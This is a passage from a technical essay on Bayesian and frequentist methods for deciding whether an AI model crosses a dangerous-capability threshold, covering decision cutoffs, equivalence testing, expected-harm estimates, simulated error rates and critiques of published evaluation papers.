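The average is the least likely to exceed 0.5 because several families would need high rates at once. The probability for a new family reflects the whole spread between families, because the AI model has not attempted any of its tasks. In a full hierarchical model, the 30 results would also shift this probability by changing the estimate of the common distribution. The three families' rates have probabilities of 0.91, 0.79 and 0.60 of being below the threshold. The probability that all three are below it is the product, 0.43, so the probability that the highest rate is above it is 0.57.

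The developer would act on every quantity except the average with *c* at 0.1, but only on the highest rate with *c* at 0.5. An evaluator who chose the quantity after seeing the results could therefore get either decision without changing the data, the prior or the cutoff.

The choice should depend on how the harm would happen. If an attacker can succeed by any of several methods, the highest rate is the natural one to use. If every plausible attack depends on one difficult step, the rate in the family that tests that step makes more sense. The rate in a new family is appropriate when the tested tasks are only a sample of what people might use the AI model for. The average is easiest to estimate, which is probably why it is the most tempting, but it can stay low while the model becomes very good at one dangerous skill.

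The probability that the highest rate exceeds the threshold rises with the number of families, so the plan has to fix both the quantity and the list of families.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate success rate for each task in a benchmark. They then use the same posterior to calculate the average rate, the lowest rate, and the number of tasks whose rate is above a chosen level. All three results describe only the tasks already in the benchmark.

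### A middle zone for unclear results

With a single cutoff, the developer must decide after every test whether to treat the threshold as crossed. An evaluator who can run more trials may prefer two cutoffs. The developer then treats the threshold as crossed if the probability reaches the higher cutoff and as not crossed if it falls to the lower one. If the probability is between them, testing continues.

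With a threshold of 25%, a uniform prior and 20 trials, a plan might rule the capability in if the exceedance probability is at least 0.5 and rule it out if the probability is at most 0.05. With 0 or 1 successes, the probability is at most 0.02, so the evaluator can stop. With 5 or more, it is at least 0.57, and the developer acts. With 2, 3 or 4, it is 0.07, 0.19 or 0.37 respectively, so the evaluator runs another 20 trials and then applies the ordinary cutoff of 0.1. The developer then acts if there are 7 or more successes in the 40 trials.

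The extra trials are worth running if they are likely enough to change the decision. After 3 successes in 20, a developer with *c* at 0.1 who could not test further would act, with an 81% probability that the action was unnecessary. Another 20 trials have a 53% chance of bringing the exceedance probability below 0.1. They reduce the expected cost of error by about 0.30 × *F*, allowing for the remaining risk of a miss. If *F*, the cost of a false alarm, is $1 million, the saving is about $300,000, while 20 trials at $200 each cost $4,000. The calculation leaves out any harm during testing, so the plan must also specify which precautions apply in the meantime.

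More trials of the same kind are not always the best remedy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no harmful outputs can shift the odds between a high rate of harm and an acceptable one. If the high rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 138 independent prompts without a harmful output halve the odds of the high rate. By Kaur's formula, lowering the probability of the high rate from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 437 such prompts, or about 4,400 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

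A test that separates the two possibilities more sharply needs far fewer trials. Suppose skilled testers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous AI model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failure would then cut the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.5 to 0.1. These rates are illustrative, and a real evaluator would have to justify theirs. A high rate of successful attacks does not by itself make a test informative, because if the testers would succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failure would give no evidence about which kind they had.

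### What repeated looks do to the guarantees

Using a middle zone means looking at the results more than once. The posterior after 40 trials is the same whether or not the evaluator looked after 20, because the likelihood depends only on the results. So if true success rates are distributed as the prior assumes, about 95% of the evaluations that stop at an exceedance probability of 0.95 will involve AI models whose rates are above the threshold, no matter how often the evaluators looked.

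Frequentist guarantees concern how often a procedure goes wrong for an AI model with a given true rate, and repeated looks at the data affect this. Suppose the true rate is exactly at the 25% threshold, so the AI model has not exceeded it, and the evaluator stops and declares a breach whenever the exceedance probability reaches 0.95. With a uniform prior, that takes at least 9 successes in 20 trials, which has a 4.1% chance of happening. If the evaluator looks again at 40 trials, where 15 successes are enough, the chance of a false alarm by the second look is 7.6%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

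Both calculations are correct. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over the AI models that the prior describes, very few of which have rates exactly at the threshold. The guarantee is of little use if the prior is badly wrong. A developer or regulator worried about AI models close to the threshold will also want the frequentist figures, which the evaluator can supply by fixing in advance when to look at the data and simulating the whole procedure before the evaluation starts.

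Because the posterior is valid, evaluators can use early results to decide how to allocate later trials. Kher and colleagues repeat the tasks that should most reduce uncertainty about how many success rates exceed a chosen level. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs on average than spreading them evenly. It helped little on a test of harmful requests, because the AI model consistently refused nearly all of them. Kher and colleagues note that some frequentist intervals for such evaluations assume a sample size fixed in advance.

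### Why overlapping intervals do not show equivalence

Checking whether a credible interval includes the threshold, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend, implicitly sets *c*. If the posterior is roughly symmetrical, a 95% interval lies entirely above the threshold only when the exceedance probability is at least about 0.975. A developer that acts only then treats a false alarm as 39 times as bad as a missed capability. One that acts unless the whole interval is below the threshold treats a missed capability as 39 times as bad as a false alarm.

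They also give a rule for comparing two AI models. If the models' 95% intervals do not overlap, their performance differs. If the intervals overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models perform equivalently.

The first part of the rule is safe but rather strict. If one AI model solves 500 of 1,000 tasks and another solves 550, their intervals run from 0.47 to 0.53 and from 0.52 to 0.58. These overlap slightly, so the result counts as inconclusive. Yet the probability that the second model has the higher success rate is about 0.99, assuming uniform priors and independent results.

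The third part is a mistake, because an interval can contain another just by being wide, and a wide interval means the evaluator knows little. Suppose the older AI model solves 500 of 1,000 tasks and a new one solves 5 of 10. The new model's interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.77 and contains the older model's interval, so the two models count as equivalent under the rule. Yet there is about a 50% probability that their true success rates differ by more than ten percentage points.

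The rule can also miss equivalence. If two AI models solve 5,000 and 5,010 of 10,000 tasks, their intervals are almost equally wide and slightly offset, so neither contains the other. The result is "inconclusive", although the probability that the two success rates are within two percentage points of each other is above 0.99.

This matters when developers compare a new AI model with an older one they consider safe. Under the containment rule, they could clear the new model by running very few trials.

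The better method is to calculate the posterior of the difference itself. For each draw from the fitted model, the evaluator subtracts one success rate from the other, which accounts for any correlation between the two estimates. The probability of equivalence is the share of draws in which the difference is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand. With a margin of five percentage points, this probability is only 0.26 for the comparison based on ten trials.

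A safety decision usually depends only on whether the new AI model is better than the old one by more than the margin. In the same example, with a margin of ten points, the probability that it is equals 0.25. A developer who had set *c* at 0.1 would have to act or collect more trials. The margin, like τ, has to come from a judgement about how much extra ability would matter.

### From a success rate to expected harm

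The discussion so far has assumed a threshold, but a developer needs some reason to act when an AI model solves 25% of the test tasks rather than 10% or 60%, because solving test tasks does no harm in itself. The cost formula has a related weakness because it assigns the same cost to missing a model just above the threshold as to missing one far above it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put cyber and biological thresholds on a common scale of expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the results across types of attack, and adjust for how widely the developer releases the AI model.

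Their estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies shows how a test result is used in the calculation. They assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year, that 60% succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, for a total of $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 trials.

Public access to an AI model at that level would cause an estimated $67.9 billion a year in extra harm across ten types of attack. The estimate is $55.9 billion for a model that completes the simulation in 2 of 10 trials, and $49.9 billion for one that never completes it. Most of the total comes from phishing and other simple attacks. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a rough reference point, taken from a California law that applies it to a single incident. Even the estimate for a model that never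 completes the simulation is about 50 times that, so these figures cannot be used to choose which completion rate should be the threshold.

Their proposed minimum standard for cyber risk does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would strengthen safeguards once the AI model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, which no AI model had achieved before 2026. Computing budgets affect the results, so they fix the budget at 100 million tokens (the units of text that an AI model processes). To avoid relying on one lucky success, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a type of exact confidence interval, to be above zero. This requirement fails because the lower end is above zero after any success (about 0.25% for 1 success in 10 trials), so the developer would still act on the first completion.

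A threshold of exactly zero does not work with exceedance probabilities either, because any continuous prior already gives a probability of 1 that the rate is above zero. The evaluator has to choose a positive threshold, such as 5%, which Anterola and colleagues avoided doing because someone would have to defend the number. With a 5% threshold and a uniform prior, zero completions in 10 trials leave an exceedance probability of 0.57. It would take 44 trials with no completions to bring this below 0.1.

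Anterola and colleagues also treat observed success rates as true ones when they estimate harm. For the two types of attack that depend on the simulation, the extra harm is $30 billion multiplied by the success probability. They count this extra harm as zero when an AI model has zero completions in 10 trials. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 1/12, which would add $2.5 billion. Since harm is proportional to the success probability, the expected harm depends on the posterior mean and not on the exceedance probability. A developer that trusted the other inputs could then compare expected harm directly with the cost of acting.

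Those inputs are the main difficulty. Anterola and colleagues say that the attack volumes, success probabilities and effects of release conditions are their own illustrative values, which a mature version would replace with evidence and structured expert estimates. They chose the baseline figures for the ten attack types to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of annual cybercrime damage with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For attacks on corporate networks, multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they took from the simulation. They also used single values throughout and left for later the simulations that would carry the uncertainty through to the result.

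For biological weapons they propose no working threshold, because there is no validated test of the whole process and almost no record of real attacks from which to estimate success rates. They sketch a future rule in which the developer would act if the 90th percentile of the estimated increase in an attacker's chance of success was above a stated ratio, such as two. This is equivalent to an exceedance rule with *c* set to 0.1, because the 90th percentile is above two when there is more than a 10% probability that the increase is above two.

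Estimating an attacker's chance of success from a benchmark takes judgement at each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt for this. The respondent is told the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can solve consistently, and estimates how often a given type of attacker would succeed at one step of an attack with the model's help, giving a best estimate, a minimum and a maximum. An evaluator could use these estimates to work back from an unacceptable level of harm to a success rate on the benchmark, with a range that reflects the respondents' uncertainty.

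Jackson and colleagues propose combining such estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. In a network for phishing, for example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email might depend on how well the AI model writes and how well the company filters its email. The evaluation's whole posterior could be one input to the network. Developers would then avoid treating an AI model as risky on one side of a threshold and safe on the other, a practice that Jackson and colleagues criticise.

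A network would also let analysts change one input at a time to see which matters most, or work backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes. Evaluators could use the results to decide which task families to give the most trials. But Jackson and colleagues' phishing network is only an illustration, and they acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into the probabilities it needs. Experts would have to supply many of these probabilities, and analysts would have to keep revising the network's structure as attacks and defences changed.

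## What simulations show about error rates

Before adopting a decision rule, an evaluator can work out its operating characteristics, which are how often it reaches right and wrong decisions under assumed true success rates. The binomial formula gives these frequencies directly for the simplest rules. A full hierarchical model has no such formula, so evaluators estimate the frequencies by simulation.

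### Simulating an evaluation

The evaluator starts by assuming true success rates, for example 20% in four task families and 70% in a fifth. A computer simulates ten results for each family at those rates, runs the planned analysis, and records which families the rule flags as above the threshold. After several thousand repetitions, the miss rate is the share of runs in which the rule did not flag the fifth family, and the false alarm rate is the share in which it flagged a weak family. The evaluator then repeats the process with other assumed rates, such as every family weak or every family close to the threshold. Medicines regulators ask for simulations of this kind, as a later section describes.

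Simulated evaluations need to include any step the plan allows, such as a second look at the data or the exclusion of crashed trials, because a simulation tests only what it includes. The evaluator also has to decide whether the success rates change between runs. The simulation study in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) draws one set of success rates, keeps it fixed, and redraws only the counts of successes. This gives error rates for that set of success rates. Drawing new success rates in every run gives an average error rate over many sets, which can be low even if the rule fails badly for a few of them.

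The precision of a simulated error rate depends on the number of runs. If a rule goes wrong 10% of the time, 5,000 runs will usually estimate that rate to within about 0.8 percentage points.

### An exact case with ten trials

A single task family with ten trials can be analyzed without simulation. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the developer acts when the exceedance probability is above 0.5. With a uniform prior, 6 successes give a probability of 0.73, so the rule flags the family. Five successes give exactly 0.5, so the plan has to specify what happens in a tie, and in this example the developer does not act.

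With the pooled prior from the earlier example, Beta(1.6, 6.4), 7 successes give a probability of 0.42 and 8 give 0.61, so a family needs 8 successes to be flagged. The version that estimated the spread from three candidate distributions falls between the two analyses. If the other four families score 1, 0, 2 and 1 as before, it flags the fifth at 7 successes.

| True success rate | Uniform prior (flags at 6) | Estimated spread (flags at 7) | Fixed pooled prior (flags at 8) |
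|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 38% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 65% | 38% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 99% | 93% |

Each figure is the chance of a flag, which is a false alarm in the rows up to 0.5 and a correct detection in the rest. Switching from the uniform prior to the fixed pooled prior cuts detection from 85% to 38% for a family with a true rate of 0.7, and cuts false alarms from 17% to 1% for a family at 0.4. The reduction in false alarms is larger when there are many such families. With four families at 0.4, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 52% to 5%.

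Small details of the plan can matter as much as the prior. If the developer acted on ties, 5 successes would be enough to flag a family under the uniform prior. The detection rate at a true success rate of 0.7 would rise to 95%, and the false alarm rate at 0.4 would rise to 37%.

Which rule is better depends on the AI models and tasks the evaluator will meet. If success rates follow Beta(1.6, 6.4), about 31 of every 1,000 families have a true rate above 0.5. The uniform prior detects 17 of them and raises 31 false alarms, while the pooled prior detects only 4 and raises 2. A cutoff of 0.5 is meant to minimize total mistakes, and the pooled prior makes fewer, 29 against 45. A developer more worried about misses might use a cutoff of 0.1. The pooled prior then flags a family at 5 successes and detects about three quarters of the 31, with 78 false alarms. The poor detection in the table therefore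 comes from the cutoff as well as the pooling.

With one family and a fixed prior, the prior and the cutoff together determine only how many successes trigger a flag, so changing either one trades misses against false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error takes more trials. With 40 trials and a cutoff of 0.5, the pooled prior gives a 97% chance of detecting a true rate of 0.7 and a 2% chance of a false alarm at a true rate of 0.4. The uniform prior gives 99% and 7%, so the choice of prior matters much less than it does with fewer trials.

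These calculations assume independent trials. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) estimates that on four sets of attack prompts, counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the ten trials are instead five tasks attempted twice each, and both attempts at a task always have the same outcome, false alarms at a true rate of 0.4 rise from 17% to 32% with the uniform prior and from 1% to 9% with the pooled prior. A simulation of only independent trials would miss this increase.

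### How often error bars contain the true rate

Most published error bars for AI evaluations rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The 95% interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a success rate *p* observed in *n* trials, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this method when many developers reported no error bars. Miller, who works at Anthropic, also advised evaluators to adjust standard errors for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error. To compare two AI models, Miller recommended analysing the difference between their scores on each question, which removes some of the noise from question difficulty.

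Miller's paper also shows how to work out in advance how many questions an evaluation needs. In one example, detecting a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. By the same formula, an evaluation with 30 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should not use the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. To test this, they drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They calculated several kinds of interval for every data set and measured the coverage of each kind, which is the share of intervals that contained the true rate. A 95% interval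 should have 95% coverage.

With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. Coverage is worse in smaller evaluations, and an exact calculation for the same set-up with ten questions puts it at about 77%.

Much of the failure comes from extreme scores. If an AI model fails every task, the estimated standard error is zero. For 0 successes in 20 trials, the method therefore gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the evaluator had proved that the AI model could never succeed. A uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval from about 0.001 to 0.16. This defect is serious for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who often see no successes.

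Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size. In the simplest test this was guaranteed, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior. The Wilson interval, a frequentist method that takes one line of code, did about as well. So for a single success rate with independent questions, the simulation gives good reason to abandon the usual formula but little reason to prefer Bayesian methods.

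Their tests with mismatched priors are more informative. They kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true rates from narrower distributions, centred on about 17%, 50% or 83%. The credible intervals became too wide, though this problem diminished fairly quickly with more data. The intervals' coverage generally did not fall below that of the standard method. They also tried fixed true rates, including 95%, and got similar results.

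In all these tests the prior was broader than the truth. A pooled prior can instead be too narrow, concentrated on low success rates when one family's rate is high. With a Beta(1.6, 6.4) prior and ten trials, the 95% credible interval never contains a true rate of 0.9, even after ten successes, so coverage for such a family is zero. Averaged over families whose rates follow the prior, coverage is still exactly 95%, because so few of them have rates near 0.9.

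The strongest argument for hierarchical analysis comes from a simulation of clustered questions by Bowyer and colleagues. Each cluster had its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the AI model's overall rate. The standard intervals had poor coverage in small samples, with or without the adjustment for clusters that Miller recommends. Only a Bayesian analysis that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size, and its coverage stayed close to right when the true rates did not match the prior. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage for the overall rate, so their results do not show how well such an analysis detects one unusually strong cluster.

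The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the use of the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and most of Miller's examples are benchmarks of that size.

### Narrower intervals from mixed models

Keller and colleagues used simulated and real benchmarks to test generalised linear mixed models. These are hierarchical models of the kind described earlier, in which each question has its own difficulty on the logit scale.

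Evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy with generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the AI model's success rate on the particular questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an AI model always solves 10 of 20 tasks and always fails the others. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for its generalised accuracy runs from about 30% to 70%, because another 20 tasks might have been easier or harder. A capability threshold is usually about generalised accuracy, so a simulation has to count wrong conclusions about generalised accuracy as errors.

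According to NIST, when the mixed models were well specified, they gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averages, with less uncertainty. A statistical model is well specified when its assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties and the independence of questions, match the way the data arose. If the questions come in near-identical pairs and the analyst treats them as independent, for example, a 95% interval will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4, and its coverage will fall to roughly 83%.

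NIST points out that mixed models also offer some ways to check their assumptions. These checks work best with plenty of data. Twenty trials could hardly show whether task difficulties follow a bell curve or whether a few tasks are very different from the rest, so an evaluator who can run only a few trials needs to simulate both possibilities in advance.

### Cancer trials with one group that differs

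For more than a decade, cancer researchers have simulated hierarchical models with few groups and few patients. Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, compared running an independent trial for each patient group with running a single trial that pools the groups in a hierarchical model. Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, concluded from their own simulations that the hierarchical approach did not work well in trials this small, because the results contained too little information to determine whether pooling was appropriate.

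*A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model* (Chu and Yuan, 2018) reports simulated trials of one drug on four types of tumour, with up to 30 patients of each type and two interim analyses at which a group could stop early. A response rate of 20% meant the drug did not work, and 35% was the target. Chu and Yuan set each method's cutoff to give 10% false positives per group when the drug worked for none of the four, and ran 5,000 simulated trials for each of 33 sets of true response rates.

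They tested two hierarchical models, one with an inverse-gamma prior on the variance between groups, the type Gelman had warned against, and the other with a half-normal prior. They also tested their own calibrated method, which measures how much the groups' results differ and converts that into a degree of pooling using a formula fixed before the trial.

| True response rates | Result | Separate analyses | Hierarchical, inverse-gamma | Hierarchical, half-normal | Calibrated |
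|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four 35% | Detection | 72% | 97% | 95% | 81% |
| Three 45%, one 20% | False positives | 10% | 55% | 49% | 12% |
| One 45%, three 20% | Detection | 95% | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| | False positives | 10% | 29% | 22% | 11% |
| One 35%, three 20% | Detection | 72% | 57% | 65% | 69% |
| | False positives | 10% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| One 35%, three 15% | Detection | 72% | 41% | 53% | 67% |
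| | False positives | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

When the drug worked equally well for all four tumour types, pooling raised the chance of detecting the effect from 72% to as much as 97%. When it worked for only three, the hierarchical models wrongly declared it effective for the fourth about half the time. Such uneven effects occur in practice: *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites a trial in which the response to one drug combination differed greatly between tumour types with the same genetic change.

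When one group had a true response rate of 35% and the others 20%, the hierarchical models did worse than separate analyses on both kinds of error. They lowered the estimate for the strong group and raised the estimates for the weak ones. Since the weak groups' true rate was exactly at the 20% threshold, even a small increase in their estimates caused many false positives. When their true rate was 15%, false positives were rare, but the models lowered the strong group's estimate further, and the inverse-gamma version failed to detect the strong group 59% of the time.

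Chu and Yuan attribute the false positives to the difficulty of estimating the variance between groups from only four groups, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When two groups responded at 45% and two at 20%, the half-normal version's average estimate of the variance was 0.45, close to the four logits' actual variance of 0.47, yet it still gave 33% false positives. Even with the right variance, a hierarchical model shrinks every group towards the centre, and with 30 patients per group the shrinkage is large enough to change decisions. In the same scenario, the calibrated method set the variance to about 23,000, which effectively switched off pooling.

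That method avoids most of the damage but gives up most of the benefit, since detection with four responsive groups rises only to 81%. It also has trouble with moderate differences. With response rates of 30% in three groups and 20% in the fourth, its false positive rate was 20%, though the inverse-gamma version's was 52%. Researchers can, however, write its formula into the protocol before they see any results, because it depends only on the two response rates and the planned group sizes.

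Pooling did better in other simulations. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* reports that pooling raised power and reduced false positives, compared with a standard two-stage trial design, when all the groups were alike. In mixed cases, it did about as well as not pooling. The harm from pooling therefore depends on the priors, stopping rules and response rates that the researchers assume, so an AI evaluator cannot apply an error rate from a cancer trial to a different plan.

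### Setting the cutoff to catch an outlier

Cancer researchers usually set the cutoff to limit false positives and then check how much power remains. For an AI evaluator, missing a single strong task family among weak ones is usually worse than a false positive, and the standard hierarchical models lost power in that case.

The power gained by pooling when all groups respond matters less in an AI evaluation than in medicine. A drug company wants to know about each tumour type, whereas a developer that strengthens its safeguards as soon as any family exceeds the threshold needs only one correct flag. If separate analyses each have a 72% chance of detecting a strong family, they have an over 99% chance of flagging at least one of four strong families, so pooling adds almost nothing except protection against false alarms.

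An AI evaluator could therefore reverse the medical procedure. In the plan, the evaluator would specify an outlier that the evaluation must be able to find, such as one family at 70% among four at 20%, and require a detection rate of at least 90%. The evaluator would then choose the cutoff by simulation and report the resulting false alarms. The review *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* describes the same use of simulation to calibrate decision criteria for drugs.

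In the ten-trial case, this requirement means flagging a family with 5 or more successes. The rule has a 95% chance of detecting a family with a true success rate of 0.7, and its chance of a false alarm is 37% for a family at 0.4 and 3% for one at 0.2. An evaluator with the fixed pooled prior gets this rule by setting *c* to 0.1, and one with the uniform prior gets it by setting *c* to 0.5 and acting on ties. Two reviewers who disagree about the prior could therefore agree on how many successes should trigger action. Setting a threshold is less simple when the spread is estimated, because the number of successes one family needs depends on the other families' results.

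This cutoff may conflict with the one derived from the losses assigned to errors. Suppose those losses imply a *c* of 0.1, but in simulations the rule detects the outlier often enough only when *c* is 0.02. Lowering the cutoff would restore detection, but the exceedance probability would no longer have the meaning assumed in the loss formula. It would usually be better to change the statistical model, either by using a heavy-tailed distribution or by analysing the most dangerous family separately, and then rerun the simulations before any real trials begin.

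## Demonstrations on benchmark results

In a simulation, evaluators can check estimates against known success rates, but they have to assume how those rates vary between tasks. Benchmark results come from real AI models, so they can show whether such assumptions are reasonable. The true success rates are unknown for real models, but evaluators can estimate them closely by running many trials.

The most detailed demonstration is in the HiBayES paper, where Luettgau and colleagues applied hierarchical models to three sets of results from AI models of 2024 and early 2025.

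### Coding and reasoning scores for one AI model

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their estimates were 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). They introduce the example with the problem of deciding whether an AI model has reached a capability threshold, but do not set a threshold or calculate an exceedance probability. With τ at 50%, the coding results would give an exceedance probability of about 0.02.

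The paper argues that conventional statistics are overconfident here because the standard errors are much narrower than its credible intervals. But one standard error on either side of an average makes a 68% interval, which would be narrower than a 95% credible interval even if the two methods agreed perfectly. The conventional 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the paper's.

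They also object that a t-test needs equal numbers of coding and reasoning questions, which would force them to discard reasoning questions or pad out the coding ones. That is true of the paired test they chose, but the questions do not form pairs, and a test for independent groups works with unequal numbers.

The two approaches differ on overall performance. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives 78%, because most questions are about reasoning, while the hierarchical model estimates an overall rate midway between the two domains. An evaluator who wanted the domains to count equally could also just average the two domain scores.

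### A narrow prior that large samples conceal

On the logit scale, 47% is −0.12 and 84% is 1.66, so the two domains are about 1.8 apart, but the half-normal prior on the spread between domains has a scale of only 0.1. Pairs of domains simulated from this prior, with a centre near 50%, would differ by about two percentage points on average. The observed gap is 37 points, and a gap that large has a probability of less than one in a million under the prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, which would have exposed this problem by simulating results from the prior alone to see whether they are believable.

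Large samples hid the problem, as the shrinkage formula given earlier shows. When a domain's success rate is 47%, its own results receive these weights:

| Trials in the domain | Weight with a spread of 0.1 | Weight with a spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 71% |
| 100 | 20% | 96% |
| 1,257 | 76% | over 99% |

With ten trials and a spread of 0.1, 98% of the weight goes to the common centre, so the AI model's actual coding results barely affect the estimate.

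Even with 1,257 questions, fixing the spread at 0.1 would have raised the coding estimate to about 53%. It stayed at 47% because the hierarchical model estimates the spread from the data. Thousands of answers showed clearly that the domains differed, which would have raised the fitted spread to about 0.35. At that value, the coding results get about 97% of the weight.

Ten trials per domain would be too few to learn much about how success rates vary between domains. Suppose an AI model solved 5 of 10 coding tasks and 8 of 10 reasoning tasks. Equal success rates could easily produce those scores, so the estimated spread between domains would stay close to its prior. The estimated success rates for both domains would be a little over 60%, and less than one percentage point apart.

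Luettgau and colleagues recommend their approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They could have tested that advice by drawing 20 of the 8,025 answers at random, fitting the same equations and comparing the estimates with the full results, but the paper contains no such test.

### Two AI models on four benchmarks

A larger example adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks. The coding questions come from MBPP (257 basic Python problems) and DS-1000 (1,000 data science problems), and the reasoning questions come from BoolQ (3,270) and RACE-H (3,498). The statistical model nests benchmarks within domains and domains within AI models, with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on the spread at every level.

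The hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests led to the same conclusions. GPT-4o did better than Claude on both DS-1000, where their intervals were 47% to 53% and 34% to 40%, and BoolQ, where they were 80% to 83% and 75% to 78%. The hierarchical model also shows that the difference is smaller on BoolQ, as would a conventional confidence interval for each difference. Calculated from Luettgau and colleagues' t-values, those confidence intervals are roughly 9 to 18 percentage points for DS-1000 and 3 to 7 for BoolQ. Luettgau and colleagues see this information as an advantage of the hierarchical model over a t-test, which shows only whether a difference is significant. Both AI models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question, as Miller recommended, would probably have made either analysis more precise.

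Separating the benchmarks also changes the meaning of the earlier coding score. Claude solved about 37% of DS-1000, which supplies four fifths of the coding questions, so an average of 47% implies that it solved roughly 85% of MBPP. Both scores fall outside the 44% to 49% interval that the simpler analysis gave for coding. That interval is a precise estimate for this mixture of questions, but Claude's score on a third coding benchmark could easily fall far outside it.

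### Tasks that an AI model always or never solves

The third HiBayES example uses GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and is the closest of the three to an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Luettgau and colleagues ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview on 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and varied how much reasoning o1 and o3-mini could do. They collected 11,650 observations, but coverage was uneven. Ten attempts at every task would produce 1,650 observations, but GPT-4.5-preview had only 789.

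Most of the tasks showed the all-or-nothing pattern described earlier, which a binomial distribution with the same success rate for every task cannot produce. If the rate were 50% for every task, an AI model would pass all ten attempts or fail all ten on only 0.2% of tasks.

A beta-binomial model gives each task its own success rate, drawn from Beta(*pφ*, (1−*p*)*φ*), where *p* is the average rate and *φ* determines how similar the tasks' success rates are. If *p* is 0.5 and each task is attempted ten times, about 2% of tasks would succeed every time or fail every time when *φ* is 10, compared with about 55% when *φ* is 0.5.

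Whether the evaluator treats trials as independent or accounts for their grouping by task can change a decision. Suppose an AI model makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeds in 30 of the 200 trials, all of them on three tasks that it solved every time. The threshold τ is 25%. If the evaluator treats the trials as independent and uses a uniform prior, the exceedance probability is less than 0.001. If the evaluator accounts for the grouping, the data amount to 3 successes in 20, and the exceedance probability is 0.19. A developer who acts when this probability exceeds *c* = 0.1 would act only on the second analysis.

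Luettgau and colleagues compared statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data, with a penalty for flexibility. A beta-binomial model that included reasoning effort did better than two binomial models, one with reasoning effort and one without, so they recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations.

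The advice is reasonable, but the comparison supports it less directly than it seems. The paper describes the binomial version with reasoning effort as ignoring differences between tasks, yet that version's equation has a separate term for each task, as does the beta-binomial one. The beta-binomial version adds variation for each combination of task, AI model and reasoning effort, so it would fit better if, for example, o1 always solved a task that o3-mini always failed. WAIC only ranks the candidates, so the best of the three can still predict badly.

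They concluded from the fitted beta-binomial model that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks. The cleanest way to test whether reasoning effort matters at all is to compare the two binomial versions, because the beta-binomial version differs from the one without reasoning effort in two ways.

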